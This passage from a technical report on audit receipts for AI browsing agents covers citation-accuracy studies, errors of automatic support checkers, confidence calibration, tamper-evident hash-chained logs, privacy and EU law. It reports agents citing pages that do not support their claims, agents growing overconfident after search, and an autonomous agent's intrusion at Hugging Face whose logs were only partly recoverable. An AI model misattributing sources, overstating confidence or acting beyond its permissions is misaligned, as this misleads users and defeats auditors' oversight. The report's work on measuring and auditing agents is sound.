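| C1, price | P2 | P2 |
| C2, power | P1, P4 | P1 |
| C4, noise | P4 | P4 |
| C5, owners | P5 | None |

The answer cites three of the five, so its thoroughness is 60 per cent. If partial support counted, C3 would add one success to each measure, and both would be 4/6, or 67 per cent. Anyone publishing these figures therefore needs to state how they treated partial support.

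Low thoroughness is not always a fault. Without a link to P5, the user cannot find the evidence for C5. The missing link from C2 to P4 matters less because she can already check the power on P1. Thoroughness would fall to 3/7 (43 per cent) if the press releases P6 and P7 also gave the power and counted as available support, but citing two copies of the maker's text would hardly help her.

Other studies use similar names for slightly different measures. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) defines citation precision as the share of citations that fully or partly support their claims, and citation recall as the share of claims that their citations fully support. For the heater, precision is 4/6. Recall is 3/5 if C4 counts as fully supported despite the contradiction on P1.

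### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy and thoroughness of public AI search engines and deep research agents using 303 questions, 168 on matters of public debate and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Scripts collected the answers from the products' own websites. A language model, by default GPT-5, then split each answer into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each statement, making about 80,000 comparisons.

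The researchers then compared two grids, one of the sources each statement cited and one of the sources that supported it. They also counted unsupported statements, meaning relevant statements that no listed source supported, and listed sources that the answer never cited. A later version of the paper by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gives these results for the systems as they were on 27 August 2025:

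| System | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness | Unsupported statements | Listed but never cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com search | 68% | 24% | 31% | 1% |
| Bing search | 66% | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| Perplexity search | 49% | 23% | 32% | 8% |
| GPT-4.5 search | 40% | 24% | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5 search | 31% | 18% | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79% | 88% | 13% | 0% |
| YouChat deep research | 72% | 84% | 75% | 66% |
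| YouChat ARI | 39% | 97% | 63% | 0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62% | 13% | 90% | 33% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58% | 9% | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini deep research | 50% | 27% | 54% | 15% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40 to 80 per cent, though GPT-5 search scored well below that range. A long source list did not reliably indicate good evidence. YouChat's deep research listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left about 38 of them uncited.

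The rates of unsupported statements are less reliable than they look. For GPT-5 deep research, GPT-5 search and YouChat ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100 per cent. The paper defines these as separate measures that need not total 100 per cent, so the researchers may have miscalculated one of them. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its deep research answers averaged about six citations, more than half of them accurate, yet almost no relevant statements had support from any source.

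The model's judgements also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on a sample of 100). *DeepTRACE* is good evidence that citation quality varied widely between products, but weak evidence for any one product's exact rate.

### Measurements from 2026

More recent tests suggest that agents now find relevant pages much more easily than they describe them correctly. Some failed links have addresses that never existed, as Rao and colleagues found, but most links now lead to real pages. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research queries and checked whether each cited page was relevant and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 commercial models, 81 to 96 per cent of citations led to relevant pages, but only 39 to 77 per cent supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate and GPT-5 Mini the lowest, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both at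 about 48 per cent.

Support fell when the researchers allowed an agent more tool calls, meaning more searches and page loads:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possible reason is that agents with more material write more specific claims, which are harder to support. Either way, an operator can't assume that a longer search makes citations more dependable.

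A claim can also be linked to the wrong source at different stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems in which several agents pass findings to an orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the work. In the two systems with stronger models, the lower-level agents' errors were mostly invented content, while the orchestrator's were mostly wrong citations. The system with a smaller model invented content at every stage. In multi-agent systems like these, the receipt should keep the claim and source that each agent passed on, so that an auditor can find the step where the claim stopped matching its source.

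### Errors of automatic support checkers

Nearly all these figures come from a model that judges whether a source supports a claim, and such models make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from one long report. The researchers had planted errors in about 60 per cent of the report's claims, and a person reviewed all the reference labels.

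The eight models rejected 18 to 47 per cent of the good citations. They were much better at spotting planted errors, detecting from about 86 per cent of the subtlest kinds to nearly 100 per cent of others. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the models did not differ significantly in their overall accuracy at judging whether a citation supported a claim.

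These errors can distort a measured rate considerably. Suppose 80 of an answer's 100 citations are good, and a checker rejects 30 per cent of good citations and accepts 5 per cent of bad ones. It will approve 56 good citations and 1 bad one, for a measured accuracy of 57 per cent. An operator who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (measured share − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

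Here the corrected rate is (0.57 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.80. The low support rates that Onweller and colleagues measured may therefore partly reflect a strict checker. The correction works only if the checker makes errors at the same rates on the new material.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same set of answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent, depending on the checker. On 208 pairs that people had labelled, the same five had these success rates:

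| Checker | Good citations accepted | Bad citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The checkers differ mainly in how much evidence they require. When the researchers adjusted three of them to catch the same share of bad citations, the three performed about equally well. At their usual settings, however, one of the three approved 60 to 80 per cent of the citations that another flagged. Goo and colleagues also found that giving a checker only the beginning of a page inflates the unsupported rate severalfold, so checkers should be given the whole page.

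Other researchers report closer agreement between models and people. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small model's classifications of citation failures matched those of human annotators with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 per cent of claims, and with a second annotator on 80 to 90 per cent of a different sample. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-5.2 rejected borderline claims that the second annotator accepted, so a checker's error rate depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

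An operator can set a checker's threshold to catch a chosen share of bad citations. In Goo and colleagues' method, people label a sample of unsupported citations, and the operator sorts these by the checker's support score, lowest first. With 99 such citations and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 90th score. The operator flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

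This catches at least 90 per cent of bad citations on average, as long as the new ones resemble the sample. However, a threshold based on obviously irrelevant passages caught only 37 per cent of a harder set, in which the passages were on topic but did not support the claim.

The receipt should name the checker beside each label and record how much of the page it read. For the noise claim, the entry could be:

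```json
{
  "claim": "C4",
  "text": "Its noise level is 42 decibels.",
  "links": [
    {
      "source": "P4",
      "passage": "Noise at full power: 42 dB",
      "label": "supported",
      "checked_by": "example-checker-2, full page"
    },
    {
      "source": "P1",
      "passage": "Noise at full power: 36 dB",
      "label": "contradicted",
      "checked_by": "person, full page"
    }
  ]
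}
```

A support label is also no proof that a page influenced the answer.

### What the confidence is about

The short receipt for P2 gave the price claim a confidence of "high", without saying what the model was confident about. There are three possibilities:

| Confidence that... | For the heater | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The page contains the statement | P2 gave a price of 79 euros at 09:14 | Very little, since a rule found the passage in the text |
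| The claim is true | The shop sells this heater for 79 euros | The price may have changed or belong to a smaller model |
| The recommendation suits the user | This is a good heater for her bedroom | The room may be large, or 42 decibels may keep her awake |

An agent can be almost certain that a page contains a statement and still have little reason to believe the statement. The receipt should therefore store a separate value for each kind of confidence, and leave a value empty if nobody has estimated it.

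Confidence in a recommendation can also be much lower than confidence in its parts. If five claims each have a 95 per cent chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A missed product recall would matter, but some errors, such as a slightly outdated price, would not.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be true. Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into bands by confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of long and difficult searches, agents state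 their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent, and the calculation uses five bands.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates its value with two agents that review code, one of which always states 70 per cent. If each agent gets 70 of 100 answers right, the results are:

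| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its correct answers | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence in its wrong answers | 70% | 30% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.125 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.029 |

For Agent B, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.30² = 0.029. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but a user could not tell from its confidence which answers to check. Agent B has a larger calibration error, because none of the answers it rated at 30 per cent were right, but its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster who nearly always gives the same figure can be calibrated but useless. An operator should therefore publish the Brier score as well as the calibration error.

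### Three ways to estimate confidence

The cheapest method is to ask the model. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that searching the web can make the answer less trustworthy. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on two sets of factual questions, and compared its confidence on questions that it got wrong under all three conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy, NQ questions | Confidence when wrong, NQ | Confidence when wrong, HotpotQA |
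|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16% | 88% | 86% |
| Prompted to search | 34% | 90% | 91% |
| Trained to search | 43% | 95% | 97% |

Search made the model's answers correct more often, but it also raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Most of the overconfidence was present even without search. When the model could run code to solve mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell, perhaps because a program's output gives clearer feedback than a web page.

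The tone of an answer can be just as misleading. In *DeepTRACE*, 82 per cent of Perplexity's ordinary search answers to debate questions were both one-sided and strongly confident. The figure was 6 per cent for its deep research answers, even though 63 per cent of those were one-sided.

Another method is to run the agent several times and count how often it reaches the same result. If eight of ten runs choose the same heater, the agreement is 80 per cent. This can reveal that a choice depends on chance, such as which page the agent opened first. But running the agent ten times takes ten times as much computation, and all ten runs may repeat an error from the same page. The receipt should therefore label agreement as a measure of how stable the recommendation is, not as the probability that it is right.

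An operator can also train a separate program to estimate whether a run succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses this method to evaluate confidence in an agent's whole run. For a browsing agent, the program could use signals from the receipt such as failed fetches, contradictions and undated pages. Training it requires many past runs with known outcomes, which are easier to collect for prices than for whether a user slept well. *DualStake* (2026) adds confidence estimates at each step of the search, since new pages can raise or lower uncertainty. It notes that calibration in deep research agents has received relatively little attention.

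Training can also improve the model's own confidence estimates. The simplest reward that Xuan and colleagues discuss gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 points, the same as a wrong one, so this reward may do little to encourage correct answers. Their alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0.

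This kind of training cut calibration error by up to 68 per cent relative to the comparison methods, with similar accuracy. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and learned on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The gains carried over to live web search, but the figures may not apply to the much larger models in commercial agents.

### Copies counted as independent sources

All these estimates can be wrong if the agent treats copies as separate evidence. Suppose the user wants a heater with a metal case, and before reading anything the agent gives even odds, 1 to 1, that a particular heater has one. A page reporting a metal case is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' rule each independent such page multiplies the odds by 4.

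| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent pages | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three independent pages | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| Three copies of one press release | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If three independent pages each multiply even odds by 4, the odds that the claim is true become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65. If all three pages copy one press release, the second and third would contain the same words whether or not the claim was true, so they leave the odds at 4 to 1 and the probability at 4/5. An agent that counted the copies separately would estimate a 1.5 per cent chance of being wrong when the real chance was 20 per cent.

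Mirrored pages can satisfy a rule that requires several sources, a problem *Epistemic Guard* calls "syndicated echo amplification". To prevent it, the harness should group pages by origin and count each group once. In the heater run, the maker's specification P1 belongs in the same group as the press releases P6 and P7 for any claim that rests on the maker's word, even if its text differs from theirs.

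Similarity checks will miss some dependence, such as when a journalist rewrites the press release without testing the heater. If the journalist did some checking, the article should get a factor between 1 and 4. With a factor of 1.5, the press release and the article together would give odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86 per cent. Nobody knows these factors precisely, so the calculation is more useful for exposing double counting than for giving the user a figure.

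### When to show a number, a word or only the evidence

A numerical confidence level is justified if the operator has compared similar estimates with real outcomes and found them well calibrated. The comparison needs enough cases. If 16 of 20 past claims given 80 per cent confidence were true, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. If 320 of 400 were true, the range narrows to 76 to 84 per cent. The receipt should include the method and the number of past cases beside the confidence level.

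A word is better than a number if the operator can rank claims by strength but cannot assign them reliable probabilities. Each word needs a fixed rule for when it applies. For example, "strong" could mean that two sources of separate origin support the claim and no source contradicts it. An unexplained "high" from the model has no such rule, so the receipt should keep it only as a model-reported field.

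If neither condition holds, the receipt should show the evidence without a rating. It should also omit the rating when one would hide a disagreement that the user can judge. How people react to each format matters for the display, but it cannot justify a number that the operator has never tested.

| Item | What to show |
|---|---|
| C1, price | A number if the operator has tracked enough price changes; otherwise "79 euros at 09:14 UTC" |
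| C2, power | "Strong": the maker and an independent test agree |
| C3, recalls | Evidence: "No recall listed on 3 December" |
| C4, noise | Evidence: 42 decibels in the test, 36 according to the maker |
| C5, owners | Evidence: the forum posts, with a link to P5 |
| The recommendation | Evidence: the claims behind it, and that the agent does not know the size of the room |

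## Protecting, storing and disclosing the record

The support labels and confidence values in a receipt help an auditor only if nobody has changed them since the agent delivered its answer. The operator stores the receipt and may have the strongest reason to alter it after a bad recommendation. Cryptography can expose many alterations. A durable record also preserves what the user asked for, so the operator has to limit what it stores and for how long.

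### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An operator can add each finished receipt to a log in which every record's hash depends on the record before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. *halo-record*, an open-source logging package for AI agents by Brian Kuan, builds and checks its chain in four steps:

1. The software takes the hash of the previous record, or 64 zeros if there is none.
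2. It puts that hash into the new record, writes the record in a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash.
3. It stores the new hash with the record.
4. To check the log, anyone can recompute the hashes from the first record onwards and compare them with the stored ones.

Suppose the heater receipt is record 2 of 4, and someone changes its price from 79 to 89 euros. The recomputed h(2) no longer matches the stored one. Neither do h(3) and h(4), because each hash depends on the one before it. To hide the edit, the forger has to replace every hash from record 2 onwards.

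The standard form matters because two programs can write the same data differently and get different hashes. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) bans ordinary decimal numbers from hashed data because common Python, Go and Java libraries sometimes write them differently. The heater receipt should therefore store the price as the text "79.00" or as 7,900 cents.

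### Deleted and missing records

Anyone can check a plain hash chain without a secret key, but anyone who can write to the log can rebuild the chain. If the heater receipt is record 640 of 1,000, the operator can delete it and recompute the hashes of all the later records, leaving a valid chain of 999 records. The operator could also have left the receipt out from the start.

A digital signature makes the chain harder for outsiders to rebuild. The operator signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format in which the signature also covers the previous record's hash. An intruder without the private key cannot forge a new chain, but can still delete records from the end, because the remaining records form a valid chain.

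The auditor has to get the public key separately from the receipt. Farley (2026) warns in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that a forger can put their own key in the receipt, and the forged signature will then pass the check.

A witness, a party outside the operator's control, can reveal later deletions by periodically storing the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has stored a count of 1,000, a log of 999 records is evidence of a deletion. Adding a dummy record would restore the count, but the hash would not match the one the witness stored.

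| What happens | Chain alone | With signatures | With signatures and a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a record and leaves the later hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An outsider edits a record and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| An outsider cuts off the end | Missed | Missed | Detected if the witness had covered those records |
| The operator deletes a record and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Missed | Detected if the witness had covered that record |
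| The operator never writes a record | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The longer the interval between the witness's entries, the more time an operator has to remove a receipt undetected. If the witness stores new values every hour, an operator could write the heater receipt at 09:17 and remove it at 09:40 without leaving a trace. Sending the user a signed copy of the receipt with the answer largely addresses this problem. If her copy is valid and the log has no matching record, she can show that the operator removed the record or never logged it.

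The user also has to trust the witness. As Kuan's documentation points out, an operator that runs its own witness proves nothing to its customers. An IETF draft on agent records has witnesses publish their countersignatures in a place the log's keeper cannot control, which makes it harder for the keeper to show different people different versions of the log.

A witness can show that records are missing but cannot restore them. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* quotes Kuan on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days, and according to Kuan, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. To survive a similar incident, receipts need backups that the agent cannot reach.

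### Proving that one receipt is in the log

To prove that the heater receipt belongs to a plain chain, the operator must also hand over all the later records, which concern other users. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every receipt, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose the log holds eight receipts and the heater receipt is number 3. The auditor hashes that receipt and needs only three more hashes to compute the root: the hash of receipt 4, the combined hash of receipts 1 and 2, and the combined hash of receipts 5 to 8. If her result matches the root that the witness stored, the receipt was in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof.

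| Receipts in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | up to 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | up to 20 | 640 bytes |

A membership proof for one receipt in a log of a million contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 is 19.9, rounded up). A witness can use similarly short proofs to check that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's. But a membership proof covers only one receipt and can't show that the log is complete.

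### halo-record, the IETF drafts and TRACE

Several projects now combine these techniques for AI agents:

| Project | What a valid record shows | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| halo-record | Nobody has changed the log since the witness's last entry | The witness; the operator for the contents |
| Sahu's draft | The key's holder signed these records in this order | The key's holder and the source of the public key |
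| Farley's draft | The signer recorded this decision to allow or refuse a tool call | The signer and the source of the public key |
| Gomes Marques's draft | The same, and the record existed by a given time | The signer and an outside timestamp service |
| TRACE | Particular software ran on particular hardware under a stated policy | The chip maker, the verifier and anyone with physical access to the machine |

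The drafts are working documents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it. Sahu's version expires on 17 February 2027, Farley's on 2 March 2027 and Gomes Marques's on 2 December 2026. All three are intended for "Informational" status, so they would not become internet standards even if the IETF published them.

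Other drafts divide the work differently. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator issues the records and an independent custodian registers them. This draft expires on 15 October 2026.

TRACE uses hardware to verify the software that runs an agent. A processor measures the software in a protected area of memory and signs the result with a key tied to the chip. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance for the specification, which the security company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that figure includes automated downloads and doesn't show how many operators use TRACE. The documentation for *TRACE v0.1* describes it as a developer preview that may change in ways that break compatibility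 before version 1.0.

This could help with provenance receipts because the harness writes most of their fields. An auditor who has inspected the harness's code could use TRACE to check that the same code ran during the heater search, which would give her better reason to believe that it recorded every fetch. TRACE's record is not a substitute for the receipt, since the sample record reduces the agent's tool calls to one hash and a count, and so would not contain the 79 euros or the address of P2.

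A TRACE hash is not enough to prove what an agent did, because someone still has to keep the full list of tool calls behind it. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore goes too far in saying, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the hardware guarantee does not establish that a policy is the right one, and it assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine. The foundation cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracted signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing under 1,000 dollars. This matters a great deal if the operator owns the servers, because the party under audit then has the physical access that the attack requires.

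For a shopping agent, signed receipts and an outside witness are probably enough. The operator can use any of these formats as an envelope for the provenance receipt's hash. TRACE is worth its extra complexity when users send confidential data or doubt that the operator runs the software it describes.

### False claims in signed records

A signed record can contain a false claim. If the harness misreads 97 euros as 79, or the operator invents page P2, the signature will still be valid. Rampalli (2026) calls this problem "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty" in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*.

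A second signature helps only if it comes from someone other than the receipt's signer. In Farley's format, a receipt can include evidence signed by another party, such as a regulator's statement that it had listed no recall for the heater. The auditor has to get the regulator's public key separately and confirm that the receipt's signer does not control it. Otherwise, the operator could create a second key and make its own claim look independently confirmed. The auditor must also check the statement's date and subject, since the operator could attach a genuine statement to the wrong recommendation.

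Few shops sign statements about their prices, but every address beginning with "https" uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. At the start of a connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate and agrees on secret keys with the harness. Because the harness has the same keys as the server, it could write a false response and encrypt it correctly. An ordinary recording of the connection therefore can't prove to an outsider what the server sent.

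A TLS-based proof splits the harness's keys between the harness and a notary, an outside party, so that the two run the connection together and neither sees the complete keys. The harness must commit to the data it received before it can learn enough to forge a response, and the notary then signs that commitment. TLSNotary, an open-source project, works in roughly this way and does not need the website's cooperation.

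For P2, such a proof could show that shop.example sent the line "Price: 79.00 EUR" during a connection at 09:14, while keeping any login details hidden. It would rule out a page invented by the operator, provided the notary and operator were not colluding. It would not show that the price was correct, that other visitors saw it or that the model read it. Because the method adds computation and network traffic to each page load, an operator might use it for a price that triggers an automatic purchase, but not for all nine pages in the heater run.

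### Limiting what the record exposes

The heater receipt contains the user's request, her country, the time of the search and perhaps a later purchase. A year of receipts could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a house move. Even with the request removed, the list of pages can reveal its subject. Rampalli advises people who verify such records to treat the sources an agent read as sensitive and not to keep them after the check.

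Automatic redaction catches only some personal details. According to Help Net Security, the halo-record package looks for common formats, such as those of passwords and personal identifiers. It would probably miss "My son's asthma gets worse at night", which has no such format. The package's documentation nevertheless states that secrets and personal data stay out of its records "by construction".

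Hashing a short value does not hide it either. There are only 100,000 possible five-digit postcodes, so a computer can hash them all in less than a second and find the one that matches. Adding a random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. Farley requires at least 16 bytes of salt for each field, which gives at least 2^128 possible salts. The operator must keep the salts private, because anyone who has a field's salt can guess its value in the same way.

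Farley's format also puts the salted fields of a receipt into a small Merkle tree, so the operator can reveal one field with its salt and a short proof without revealing the others. However, some fields should be revealed together. The draft forbids showing that a piece of evidence was satisfactory while hiding its source, and a "supported" label without its page and passage would be equally useless to an auditor.

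Sahu recommends leaving prompts and other content out of signed records, but an auditor of recommendations needs that content. Storing it separately solves this conflict, since the shared log needs only an entry like this invented one:

```json
{
  "record": 640,
  "written_at": "2026-12-03T09:17:00Z",
  "previous_hash": "sha256:91d0...",
  "receipt_root": "sha256:7fa2...",
  "key": "example-operator-4",
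  "signature": "b83c..."
}
```

The root covers the salted fields of the full receipt, which the operator keeps in an access-controlled store. Different people then get different parts:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| User | Her own receipt |
| Support staff | The answer, claims and failed fetches for a case she has raised |
| Auditor | Full receipts and snapshots for the cases under review |
| Witness | The number of records and the latest hash |
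| Public | Totals across many recommendations |

The system should log each time staff or auditors open a full receipt. The page-level exclusion reasons stay in the auditor's tier.

### Deletion requests and copyright

If the heater's buyer asks the operator to delete her data, the operator can erase the full receipt and its salts while leaving record 640 in the log. The chain still passes every check because none of its entries has changed. The remaining hash is effectively unreadable once the operator has also deleted the salts from its backups. The operator must not put her name or account number in the log entry, because that would keep the entry linked to her.

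An operator could misuse this procedure to erase an embarrassing receipt and blame a deletion request. To prevent this, a new log entry should state when the operator erased the contents of record 640 and on what grounds. The auditor can then count such erasures and ask for evidence of the requests. A user who still has her own signed copy can show what the erased receipt contained.

Other people may also have rights over the stored material. The snapshot of forum thread P5 contains posts by named accounts, and one of those posters could request deletion. The operator would then have to remove the snapshot from every receipt that uses it, which is easier if the operator stores each page once and the receipts refer to it by hash.

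A snapshot is also a copy of someone else's copyrighted work. Quoting one line from P2 carries little risk, but storing the whole test from P4 is harder to justify. EU law lets people do some copying for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out, and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. It is unclear whether a later audit counts as part of that analysis. US courts would decide fair use case by case. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping snapshots private, deleting them early and directing outsiders to the original page or a public archive.

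### Which legal duties reach a recommending agent

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the systems' providers and deployers (the organisations using them), respectively, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

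An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended provision, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment. Under the European Union's amending regulation, most systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

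The heater agent is not in a high-risk category, so these logging rules don't apply to it, but they would generally apply to an agent that ranked job applicants. Its operator could consult the European Commission's classification guidelines, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes as still in draft. Even for that agent, Article 12 requires a log of events but not a hash chain or a link from each claim to its source.

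The amended Act could still affect the heater agent, because it lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order operators to retain the data it needs to assess their compliance. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. An operator therefore needs a way to suspend its normal deletion schedule.

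EU rules on rankings require a general explanation of how results are ranked, not a receipt for each recommendation. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats the main ranking criteria as essential information when a service lets consumers search for products from different traders. That plausibly covers an agent that picks one heater from 30 results, although lawmakers did not write the 2019 wording for browsing agents. The directive also bans undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results, so the receipt should record whether the operator earns money from the product.

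The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. An agent that only reads other sites and answers one user privately is probably not an online platform under the Act. A separate 2019 regulation covers search engines, but the European Commission proposed repealing it in 2025.

Data protection law has the greatest effect on the heater receipt. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an operator within its scope can link a receipt to a person, whatever the system's risk category under the AI Act. Article 2(7) of the amended AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that data protection law applies alongside the Act. The operator needs a legal basis for keeping the receipt, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must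 delete the data when that purpose ends. The user can ask for a copy or for deletion, but the operator can refuse to delete data it needs for a legal duty or claim. The GDPR's extra rules on fully automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which a heater recommendation does not have.

### A retention schedule for the heater receipt

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping receipts, so the operator has to justify the period it chooses. In this example schedule, the agent made the recommendation on 3 December 2026 and the operator starts a new section of the log each month.

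| Part of the record | Delete on | Why keep it until then |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of the five pages used | 3 March 2027 | To settle disputes about the price, delivery charge or page content |
| Exact request, search queries and location | 3 March 2027 | To check whether the agent followed the user's instructions |
| Answer, claims, passages, fetch records, source decisions and account link | 3 December 2027 | To find and warn users if a source later proves false or dangerous |
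| Hashes for the December 2026 section of the log | 31 January 2028 | To check the section until its last receipt has expired |

If the user buys the heater on 10 December and receives it on 14 December, EU law generally gives her until 28 December to withdraw. Keeping the snapshots for 90 days leaves about two more months for a complaint. The snapshots take up the most space and carry the greatest copyright risk, so they should be deleted early. At 10 MB per recommendation and a million recommendations a month, 90 days of snapshots would need about 30 terabytes, and a year's would need 120.

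Early deletion means that after 3 March an auditor can no longer read the rest of P2 or repeat the text extraction, though she still has the quoted price, the address and the hashes. After several months, the most useful information is which users received advice based on a particular page. Keeping it for a year lets the operator warn those users if a defect comes to light when heaters go back into use the next autumn. Keeping it longer would catch more such cases, but it is hard to justify holding a record of everyone's shopping for that purpose.

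A valid deletion request should override these dates, and a legal dispute or official order should pause deletion only for the receipts it concerns. A high-risk agent needs a different schedule because Gomes Marques's draft requires operators to keep the underlying data for as long as they must keep the receipt. Deleting the snapshots or the request early would break that rule. For the agent that ranks job applicants, the operator should keep the receipt and its underlying data for at least the Act's six months, and longer if applicants have more time to challenge a decision.

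## Showing the record to users

A secure receipt helps a user only if she reads some of it. An agent that shows more of the record lets her check more, but checking takes time, and in experiments, most people do little of it. Seeing sources can also raise trust by itself, so four links under the heater recommendation could make the buyer more confident even if she learns nothing from them.

### How much trust citations add

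In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a website ten questions of their own, which it answered briefly using GPT-4. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The website found the citations by searching Google after GPT-4 had answered, so the model had not used the cited pages. Some participants instead got random citations, taken from other people's questions.

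Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation produced most of the increase.

The researchers report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. Their analysis adds 0.39 points for having citations and subtracts 0.27 if they are random, leaving a gain of about 0.13 that the researchers did not test directly. They also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so their estimates look more precise than they are.

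*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence from 4,927 US adults. Participants rated Google's AI-written answers to nine set questions, mostly about public policy. Everyone saw the same wording, but only some people saw reference links. The links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

When the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust did not detectably change. This suggests that people overlook a single bad link, but it does not show how they would react if every link were bad.

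### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 10 per cent. A "check" meant hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the address, so even participants who checked may not have read the page. When answers had one citation, 25 per cent of people checked at least once during the session, compared with 58 per cent when answers had five.

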